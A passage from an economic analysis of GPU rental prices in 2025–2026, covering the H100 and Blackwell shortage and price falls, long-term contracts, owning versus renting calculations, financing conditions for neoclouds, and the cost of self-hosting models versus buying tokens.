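| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | – |

H100s were scarce in 2023, and companies renting them on one-year contracts paid around $3 an hour per GPU. The composite index, which gives hyperscalers the most weight, was more than twice as high. Rents then fell for about two years as more GPUs arrived. Neoclouds undercut one another to keep their GPUs rented, partly because they expected better chips to make the H100 hard to rent. In theCUBE's video interview *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, the head of Silicon Data recalled people asking in 2025 why anyone needed a price index when compute would only get cheaper.

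The one-year price rose almost 40 percent, from a low of about $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. On-demand H100s had sold out by February. When SemiAnalysis, which helps customers find GPUs, looked for a cluster of just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had nothing left. Some customers offered $14 an hour for B200s on Amazon's spot market, and others sublet parts of their own clusters. By about April, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

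Over the same months, the composite index fell slightly, from $2.84 to $2.80, so anyone following only that index would have missed the start of the shortage. The index probably lagged because posted prices make up much of it, and SemiAnalysis says those usually move late.

From spring onwards, the price figures use different measures, which makes the rise look larger than it was. The increase from $1.70 to Sarı's $3.92 in November is 130 percent, but it compares a one-year contract with on-demand rental. Comparisons within one series are more reliable. Ornn's price rose 22 percent in the month to early September, and Nebius's posted rate rose 53 percent from May to October.

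### The Blackwell chips

Rents for the B200 rose faster than for the H100. The venture investor Tunguz noted in April that Ornn's B200 price had risen from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in six weeks, and that the gap between the B200 and the H200 had grown from 28 cents to $1.80. By early September, the B200 was at $6.75 and the H200 at $4.56. Nebius raised its B300 price from $6.10 in May to $9.50 in October.

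Contract prices rose less than spot prices. The Chinese technology site 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reported on 4 December that Silicon Data's spot price for the B200 was 28 percent higher in November than in May. Prices for 12-month contracts had risen 22 percent and those for 24-month contracts 14 percent. A two-year contract covers later months, so its smaller rise suggests that buyers and sellers expected the shortage to ease before the contract ended.

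### Was it demand or supply?

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown about 2.5-fold a year. Rents fell for much of that period and then rose. Growth in chip sales didn't slow in 2026, so it can't explain the rise. Either demand started growing faster or the new chips stopped reaching the rental market.

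There is good evidence that demand grew faster. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion about three months later, largely because of its coding agents. People were also generating more images and video and using open models for more tasks. AI companies had raised large sums and were spending much of the money on GPUs.

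Tunguz observed that every major model release since September 2025 came before or during a jump in the B200's price. This is weaker evidence, because companies release models so often that some release would fall near almost any jump.

High rents deter customers less than one might expect. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, so rents could rise a long way before customers cut back. Anthropic's accounts are consistent with this. If its cost of serving customers had doubled in the first half of 2026, it would still have had more than 60 cents of each dollar of revenue left after paying that cost.

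But a company that gains an average of $5 for each dollar it spends on AI may still have thousands of tasks that barely cover their cost, and it will drop those first when prices rise. Uber's monthly cap on each employee's AI spending shows that customers do respond to large bills.

### Did dearer servers push up rents?

Servers got more expensive during the year, mainly because of memory. Around September, Hashrate Index's *Announcement* put the median asking price of a new eight-GPU B300 server at $544,280, compared with the usual price of about $400,000 in June. Spread over four years of constant use, the extra $144,000 comes to about 51 cents per GPU-hour, or $1.03 over two years. Nebius raised its B300 rate by $3.40 per GPU-hour between May and October. Even over two years, the higher server price would explain less than a third of that increase.

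It explains even less about the H100. Hashrate Index put a new H100 server at $324,438, a little less than the example server. Most H100s on the rental market were already installed, and a price rise doesn't change what their owners paid.

Expensive servers raised rents indirectly, because some operators put off building new capacity. High rents also make servers more valuable, so sellers can charge more for them. A refurbished H100 server had an asking price of $246,000, about three quarters of the price of a new one. SemiAnalysis expected higher rents to push up the prices of servers and components. It also expected neoclouds to order early to avoid the increases, which would tighten supply further.

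### How long contracts shrink the market

Model companies and hyperscalers can borrow more easily than startups, and they used this advantage to reserve new GPUs. According to SemiAnalysis's December findings, as reported by the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 in *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), five-year contracts took almost all new capacity in 2026. Deals of less than three years became rare, and the few that went through gave a distorted picture of prices. Model companies also renewed their contracts on old H100s and H200s, which would otherwise have gone back on the market.

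Long contracts make the rest of the market much more sensitive to changes in demand, even though they don't reduce the total amount of compute. A GPU on a five-year contract still does useful work, and its tenant has less need to look elsewhere. Suppose there are a million GPUs and long contracts cover 900,000. If customers want 20,000 more, total demand grows by 2 percent, but demand for the remaining 100,000 grows by 20 percent. Customers who already had on-demand GPUs tightened the market further by refusing to give them up, for fear of not getting them back.

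Growing demand was probably the main cause of the shortage, and long contracts concentrated its effect on short-term renters. The price of servers was a smaller cause of the rise in rents. Because the short-term market is small, a modest amount of extra supply can also bring rents down quickly.

### The first falls

In SemiAnalysis's data, contract prices for the B300 and GB300 fell by 10 percent in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contract lengths. At the end of the month, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply."

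GPU rental prices had fallen from their peaks by 24 November, according to Ornn figures reported in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026). Prices for the H200 and B200 were about 16 and 9 percent below their November peaks, and the B300's price was about 24 percent below its mid-October peak. An H200 still cost $6.53 an hour, 43 percent more than in early September.

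The same article reports that SpaceX, which rents out GPUs and also builds the AI model Grok, cut its asking price for Blackwell GPUs in small clusters from between $15 and $15.50 an hour to between $10 and $12. The cut of 20 to 35 percent brought the price to about what large customers such as Anthropic and Google were paying. The article cites a SemiAnalysis report to clients, which neither SpaceX nor Anthropic had confirmed.

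SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic would not renew its rental of about 50,000 H200s from SpaceX. SpaceX was offering them to new customers from early 2027 at about $5 an hour each, or about $2.2 billion a year for all of them. Anthropic's reasons are unclear, but it may need less compute than it expected or be moving the work to newer chips. In May, it had arranged to use more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre. Its stock-market filing shows that the initial terms of some of these contracts end in January and March 2027, after which either side can leave with 90 days' notice.

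### Where the new supply came from

华尔街见闻 lists three sources of capacity that SemiAnalysis thinks brought prices down. Nvidia is working with smaller cloud companies to bring more than 600 megawatts online, mostly for rentals of one to three years. SpaceX is building 3 gigawatts and plans to offer capacity for short-term rental before it has found customers. New US export rules have left about 300 megawatts, previously rented to foreign customers, without tenants.

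At SemiAnalysis's ratio of 24,000 GB300s to 50 megawatts, Nvidia's programme alone would support about 290,000 GPUs. SpaceX's 3 gigawatts, which it hasn't finished building, would support 1.4 million. Buyers can already reserve up to 20,000 GB300s for rentals starting in February 2027, which was hardly possible for most of 2026.

SemiAnalysis therefore sees the fall in prices as a sign that the market has started working again, with demand still strong. It found that more customers signed contracts as prices fell, whereas a collapse in demand would normally reduce both prices and the number of deals. There is still reason for some doubt, because a tenant for 50,000 H200s was lost and the record covers only one month.

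### Are large clusters still getting more expensive?

Musk disputed that GPU rental prices were falling generally, saying they were falling for deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer but rising, in some cases significantly, for tightly connected clusters (EconoTimes, *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises*, 28 November 2026). He also said SpaceX's average rent per GPU was still going up.

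This is plausible. Training a large model, or serving a mixture-of-experts model efficiently, takes many GPUs that can exchange data quickly. Few providers can offer such a cluster, while dozens can rent out a few servers. But SpaceX rents out GPUs, so Musk benefits if customers believe prices are rising. SpaceX's average price could also rise because more of its customers are renting large clusters at higher rates. And buyers can now reserve 20,000 GB300s, four times Musk's threshold, yet SemiAnalysis reports that buyers at this scale can bargain.

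SpaceX was itself looking for GPUs to rent. Musk wanted to run Grok on them so that the company could use all of the unrented part of its Colossus 2 data centre for training. He would accept only GB300s that were already running, not promises of future capacity. Immediately available compute was evidently still scarce at the beginning of December, regardless of what was due to arrive in 2027.

Prices of individual chips didn't all move together either. In the week to 28 November, the B300 fell 5.7 percent to $10.85 and the B200 rose 4.7 percent to $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The H100 and H200 also rose. SpaceX's $5 offer for H200s in early 2027 was 23 percent below Ornn's price for an H200 on 24 November. It is only one offer, but it suggests at least one large owner expected rents to fall within a few months.

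## When is owning a GPU cheaper than renting one?

Buying a GPU pays off if the owner has enough work for it and renting one would be expensive enough. Two calculations test this. Break-even utilisation is the share of hours the GPU must be in use for owning to be cheaper than renting, and payback time is the number of years until the rent saved covers the purchase price.

### Break-even utilisation

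break-even utilisation = hourly cost of owning at full use ÷ hourly rent

A GPU-hour on the example server costs $2.46 at full use over a four-year life, including the network, upkeep and 15 percent interest. Sarı's median price for renting an H100 on demand was $3.92 in November 2026. Owning therefore costs less per useful hour than renting on demand if the GPU is in use more than 63 percent of the time ($2.46 ÷ $3.92). The table repeats the calculation for other useful lives and rents.

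| Useful life | Cost of owning | Rent $1.70 | Rent $2.35 | Rent $2.74 | Rent $3.92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $3.00 | 176% | 128% | 109% | 77% |
| 4 years | $2.46 | 145% | 105% | 90% | 63% |
| 6 years | $1.94 | 114% | 83% | 71% | 49% |

If the figure is above 100 percent, renting is cheaper even if the GPU runs all the time. The $1.70 and $2.35 are SemiAnalysis's prices for one-year contracts in October 2025 and March 2026. A tenant on such a contract pays for every hour, so idle time costs the tenant as much as it costs an owner. For those two columns, it only matters whether the figure is above or below 100 percent.

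### Payback time

The simplest version counts only the purchase price, which is $43,750 per GPU, and electricity at 12.5 cents an hour:

payback time in hours = purchase price ÷ (rent − electricity)

At a rental price of $2.35 an hour, the owner saves $2.225 for every hour of use and recovers the purchase price after about 19,700 hours, or 2.2 years. The other columns add the omitted costs, and the last assumes that the GPU is used half the time and that a renter would pay only for the hours used.

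| Rent | Price and electricity only | With network, cooling and maintenance | With interest at 15% as well | With all costs, at half use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.70 | 3.2 years | 4.4 years | 7.8 years | Never |
| $2.35 | 2.2 years | 3.0 years | 4.3 years | 27 years |
| $2.74 | 1.9 years | 2.5 years | 3.4 years | 12 years |
| $3.92 | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.1 years | 5.4 years |

"Never" means the yearly saving, about $5,400 per GPU, is less than the $8,100 of interest. A half-used server therefore pays for itself within a six-year life only if the alternative is expensive on-demand rental.

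The fall from 3.2 years to 1.9 overstates how much buying improved over the year, partly because the $2.74 comes from a different index, which tracks completed neocloud rentals. Server prices also changed. At the September asking price of about $324,000, the simple payback at $2.74 would be 1.8 years, but a buyer whose supplier added 45 percent to the example price would wait 2.8 years. Purchase prices don't follow rents closely. The price index from Barkr, which tracks second-hand GPUs, was 118 in March 2026, up from 100 in July 2024, although Barkr put H100 rents 60 to 70 percent below their 2024 peak.

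### Why rents fall below the cost of owning

Cape Fear Advisors describe the rent of an installed GPU as moving between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is low because the owner's alternative is to leave a powered rack idle. The ceiling is what it would cost the customer to produce the same GPU-hour itself. Microsoft, for example, provided 67 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, but CoreWeave's annual report also lists it as a competitor, since it can build its own data centres.

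When there are too many chips, rents fall towards the cost of running them. In October 2025, a one-year contract for an H100 at $1.70 an hour covered five times the chip's running costs, but was 76 cents below the hourly cost of a new one spread over four years. Existing owners were still better off accepting that rate than leaving their chips idle.

Many of them had bought when rents were much higher. According to Latent Space, an AI newsletter, H100s first rented for about $4.70 an hour and then for over $8, and Nvidia told investors in 2023 to expect $4. At $4, the example server would have paid for itself in under 16 months, counting only its price and electricity.

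Suppose a neocloud bought the server at the end of 2023 and rented it out on three one-year contracts, each in the middle of SemiAnalysis's price range at the time. It would have received about $2.98 an hour in 2024, $2.00 in 2025 and $1.78 in 2026. After three years it would have recovered about 95 percent of what it spent on the server, network and upkeep, not counting interest. It would also have signed its third contract in January 2026, just before rents rose in the shortage.

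### Why rents rise above it

A provider has to recover the cost of hours it can't sell. Ornn found that customers occupied an average of 80 percent of the A100s that on-demand providers listed between March and September 2026. At that rate, a provider that charges $3.92 an hour for an H100 receives about $3.14 per available hour. It keeps about 68 cents of that after $2.46 in costs, but still has to pay for staff and space.

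The rent also covers work that an owner has to do or pay for, such as replacing faulty cards and keeping the software running. This matters most to buyers with only a server or two.

Renters also pay for the freedom to leave. A customer who rents by the month can move to a better chip when one comes out, while an owner has to find a buyer or a tenant for the old one. Ornn's estimates of contract prices in August 2026 suggest how much this freedom is worth. For an H100, the rate was 86 percent of the one-month rate on a one-year contract, 68 percent on a three-year contract and 60 percent on a five-year contract. For an H200, the five-year rate was 44 percent of the one-month rate. These are estimates, not actual offers, and part of the discount reflects an expectation that rents will fall.

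In a shortage, the ceiling that Cape Fear Advisors describe also disappears for a while, because a customer who needs GPUs next week can't build its own capacity.

### The same chip at different providers

Microsoft's list price for the H100s that Patil tested in June 2026 was $6.98 per GPU-hour. Nebius, a neocloud, charged $4.50 from October. Azure's version of the chip has slightly more memory, but that explains little of the difference. Running eight GPUs all year would cost about $174,000 more on Azure, which is half the price of the example server.

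Whether owning is cheaper therefore depends on the provider's rental price. Over four years, owning a GPU costs less than renting at Azure's list price if the GPU is in use at least 35 percent of the time, and less than at Nebius's if it is in use at least 55 percent.

Few large customers pay Azure's list price, though. Patil puts reserved and spot rates at 30 to 70 percent of on-demand rates, which would be $2.09 to $4.89 for this machine. The top of that range is still above Nebius's posted rate. A company that already keeps its data and software with Microsoft may find the difference worth paying because moving them takes time and money, but a startup with nothing to move has less reason to pay it.

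### Did rents beat the depreciation line?

In October, Sternstein (2026) used Ornn's data to argue in Andreessen Horowitz's *Charts of the Week* that old GPUs were holding their value. Sternstein compared each model's rent with a straight line falling over a six-year life and found that rents were 9 to 143 percent above the line. Every model, including the A100 from 2020, cost more to rent than it had in January.

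The result depends on where the line starts. Suppose the H100's line begins in September 2023, so that three years later it has fallen by half, and compare it with Ornn's price of $3.28 in September 2026:

| Starting rent | Line after three years | Where $3.28 stands |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 (a typical one-year contract) | $1.50 | 119% above |
| $4.70 (the first short-term rents) | $2.35 | 40% above |
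| $8.00 (the peak) | $4.00 | 18% below |

The A100's line must start after the chip's announcement in 2020, because otherwise it would have reached zero by October 2026. It presumably starts when the price data begin.

The straight line is nevertheless a fairly demanding test for younger chips. If GPUs lost 28 percent of their value each year, as Cottier and colleagues assumed, an H100 would keep 37 percent of its value after three years, compared with 50 percent on the straight line. After about four years and eight months, the straight line would give the lower value and so be the easier test.

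The date of the comparison also favored owning. Sternstein concedes that A100 and H100 rents spent more time below their lines than above them, but argues that the rise since April may be the new normal. A rent 9 percent above the line drops below it after a fall of about 8 percent, and contract prices for the newest Blackwell chips fell by 10 percent in November. Andreessen Horowitz's crypto fund has also invested in Ornn, which the fund says sells protection against falls in the value of GPUs.

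Owners care more about whether the rent covers their costs. An anonymous wiki page, *gpu depreciation*, spreads $40,000 over six years at 85 percent utilisation, which comes to about 90 cents an hour. Even the lowest one-year rent, $1.70, was nearly twice that. But with the network, upkeep and 15 percent interest included, the example server costs about $2.28 per useful hour on the same assumptions. At that cost, a new buyer would have lost money at October 2025 rents and made money at October 2026 rents.

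### Who can borrow to buy

Most neoclouds buy GPUs with borrowed money and pledge the servers, or the rent from them, as security. CoreWeave arranged a $2.6 billion loan of this kind in August 2026. The loan lasts about two years longer than the customer contracts behind it (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*). The lenders are therefore counting on CoreWeave to rent the chips out again.

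McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, describes a $5 billion loan to Musk's company xAI. If xAI stops paying, the lenders may take over its Colossus cluster and rent it out until they have their money back. McNulty doubts this would be easy, because a large cluster loses much of its value without the team that keeps it running.

Lenders became more cautious in the autumn of 2026. According to Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026), some banks were reluctant to finance new deals even with guarantees from Anthropic or Google, and neoclouds and independent data-centre operators were affected most. Nebius dropped a planned bond issue in October and borrowed $3.5 billion from Citigroup instead. The loan lasts only 364 days, and according to Second Order's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026), its interest margin rises every 90 days.

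The bond market tightened too. CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner building a data centre for Meta, sold $2.3 billion of bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar, with yearly interest of 7.875 percent, according to 董's *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, a Chinese report on The Information's coverage. At the time of the report, all four high-yield data-centre bond sales since July had involved a discount, compared with three of the ten before them, but no large deal had been withdrawn.

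Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that worldwide AI borrowing fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. Monthly totals vary widely when a few deals are very large, but the fall is consistent with the other reports.

The interest rate on a loan depends heavily on the borrower. Insider Monkey's *CoreWeave Pays SOFR +5.5%. Nebius Pays +2.5%* reports a gap of three percentage points between the two neoclouds' margins over SOFR, a benchmark interest rate for dollar loans. On the example server, that gap costs $10,500 a year, or 15 cents per GPU-hour. The comparison is rough, because Nebius's loan is short and its margin will rise. SOFR has also risen since the Federal Reserve raised rates, which The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?* identifies as a new concern for GPU borrowers.

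Over four years at full use, owning the example server costs $2.17 per GPU-hour for a company that pays 8 percent for its capital, $2.34 at 12 percent, $2.46 at 15 percent and $2.69 at 20 percent.

The size of the loan matters as much as the interest rate. Reuters gives no figure for the share of a server's price that lenders will cover. If a lender cut that share from 80 percent to 60, a buyer of 1,000 example servers would need $140 million of its own cash instead of $70 million, which a young neocloud might not have.

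Musk said in October that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres (Feeley, 2026, *Are the Neoclouds Done?*). He has an interest here, because SpaceX competes with neoclouds and had just borrowed $40 billion for GPUs. He also overstated the problem, since Citigroup had lent to Nebius the same month. But the other evidence does suggest that borrowing has become harder. Hyperscalers and other large companies with steady profits can still buy GPUs, although they pay slightly more to borrow than in January. Neoclouds can buy if they have a strong customer under contract and accept expensive or short loans. A startup usually has to pay cash or rent.

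### Leaving the cloud

The debate over renting or owning computers is older than the demand for GPUs. In *The Cost of Cloud* (2021), Sarah Wang and Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz argued that companies should start in the cloud but that staying there becomes very expensive as they grow. Their best-known example was Dropbox, which saved about $75 million over two years after moving most of its work to its own machines.

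Dropbox could easily predict how much file storage it needed, and it didn't have to worry that a new kind of server would make its old ones uncompetitive within three years. A company running AI models has less predictable demand and does have to worry about its hardware becoming uncompetitive that quickly. Unlike Dropbox, it can also pay by the token and leave the hardware to someone else.

Patil calculated the request rate at which running an open model on rented GPUs becomes cheaper than buying tokens from a closed one. At one request per second, Mixtral cost $15.25 per million answer tokens, more than the $15 Anthropic charged for Claude Sonnet 4.6. At five requests per second, it cost $3.16. Patil puts Mixtral's break-even point with the cheaper of the closed models at 1.5 to 2 requests per second, and that of two smaller open models below one.

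The comparison behind those crossovers favours self-hosting, because it sets Mixtral against Sonnet 4.6, a far better model. A company satisfied with an open model can buy its tokens from a host. Llama 3.1 8B sold for about 10 cents per million tokens in 2024. Patil's requests had two prompt tokens for every answer token, so a host would charge about 30 cents per million answer tokens, prompts included. A customer who rents an H100 at $2.60 an hour matches that price only at about 10 requests per second, or 864,000 a day. At Azure's list price, the GPU would have to run at nearly full capacity.

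Hosts can charge so little because they pool many customers' requests. Ornn estimates that an H100 running OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b produces a million answer tokens for 27 cents when fully loaded and for 64 cents under more realistic conditions. Hosts' prices for the same open model can differ by a factor of 1.8 to 5.6, so a company should compare its own costs with the price of the cheapest host that is reliable enough.

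Self-hosting is hardest to justify for very large models. Running DeepSeek-R1 on a single example server costs $21 per million answer tokens at a usable speed, while DeepSeek's peak price for its newer V4 Pro is $3.96. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* says some groups may have to accept such costs anyway, including governments and companies that want to keep a model on their own premises. For them, the paper proposes Skymizer's rival chip, at about $12 per million tokens, still three times DeepSeek's price.

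### Three buyers

Owning is rarely cheaper for a startup with uneven demand. If it needs eight H100s for 40 hours a week, about 24 percent of the time, renting them on demand at $3.92 per GPU-hour costs about $65,000 a year. Owning the example server for four years costs about $164,000 a year, as does renting on a one-year contract at $2.35 per GPU-hour. If the startup runs an open model and gets fewer than a few hundred thousand requests a day, buying tokens is probably even cheaper than renting on demand.

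In 2026, it was hard to find an available GPU to rent on demand. A startup that can't risk being turned away may have to reserve a few GPUs and rent more at peak times. By Ornn's estimates, a one-year contract for an H100 is cheaper than renting month by month only if the startup needs the GPU for more than about ten months of the year.

A firm with a steady load has a much better case for buying. Suppose it keeps ten H100 servers busy 80 percent of the time, borrows at 8 percent, employs one engineer to run them and pays 10 cents per GPU-hour for space. The servers and network cost $4.3 million up front.

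| Option | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| On demand at $3.92, paying only for hours used | $2.2 million |
| One-year contracts at $2.74 | $1.9 million |
| Owning for four years | $1.8 million |
| One-year contracts at $2.35 | $1.65 million |

Owning costs about $400,000 a year less than renting on demand, but it is cheaper than a rental contract only if the contract costs more than about $2.52 an hour. The firm should therefore ask for contract offers before it orders servers. It should also buy only if it expects to still want H100s in four years, since a new chip or a smaller model could leave it with capacity it doesn't need.

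Idle time matters little to an AI lab, because it can always give spare GPUs to research. The choice between owning and renting depends mainly on financing costs and on who bears the risk that the chips lose value. If a lab can borrow at 8 percent and its GPU provider pays 15 percent, owning 100,000 GPUs at the example server's price would save the lab about $260 million a year, provided the provider passes on its full costs. But the lab would have to raise $5.4 billion for servers and networks, and would also need data centres to house them.

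Labs have mostly signed four- and five-year leases instead of buying GPUs. These leases commit them almost as firmly as ownership would, but the provider has to raise the money. The lab can also leave when the lease ends. If Anthropic gives up its H200s, as SemiAnalysis reported, SpaceX will have to find new customers for them.
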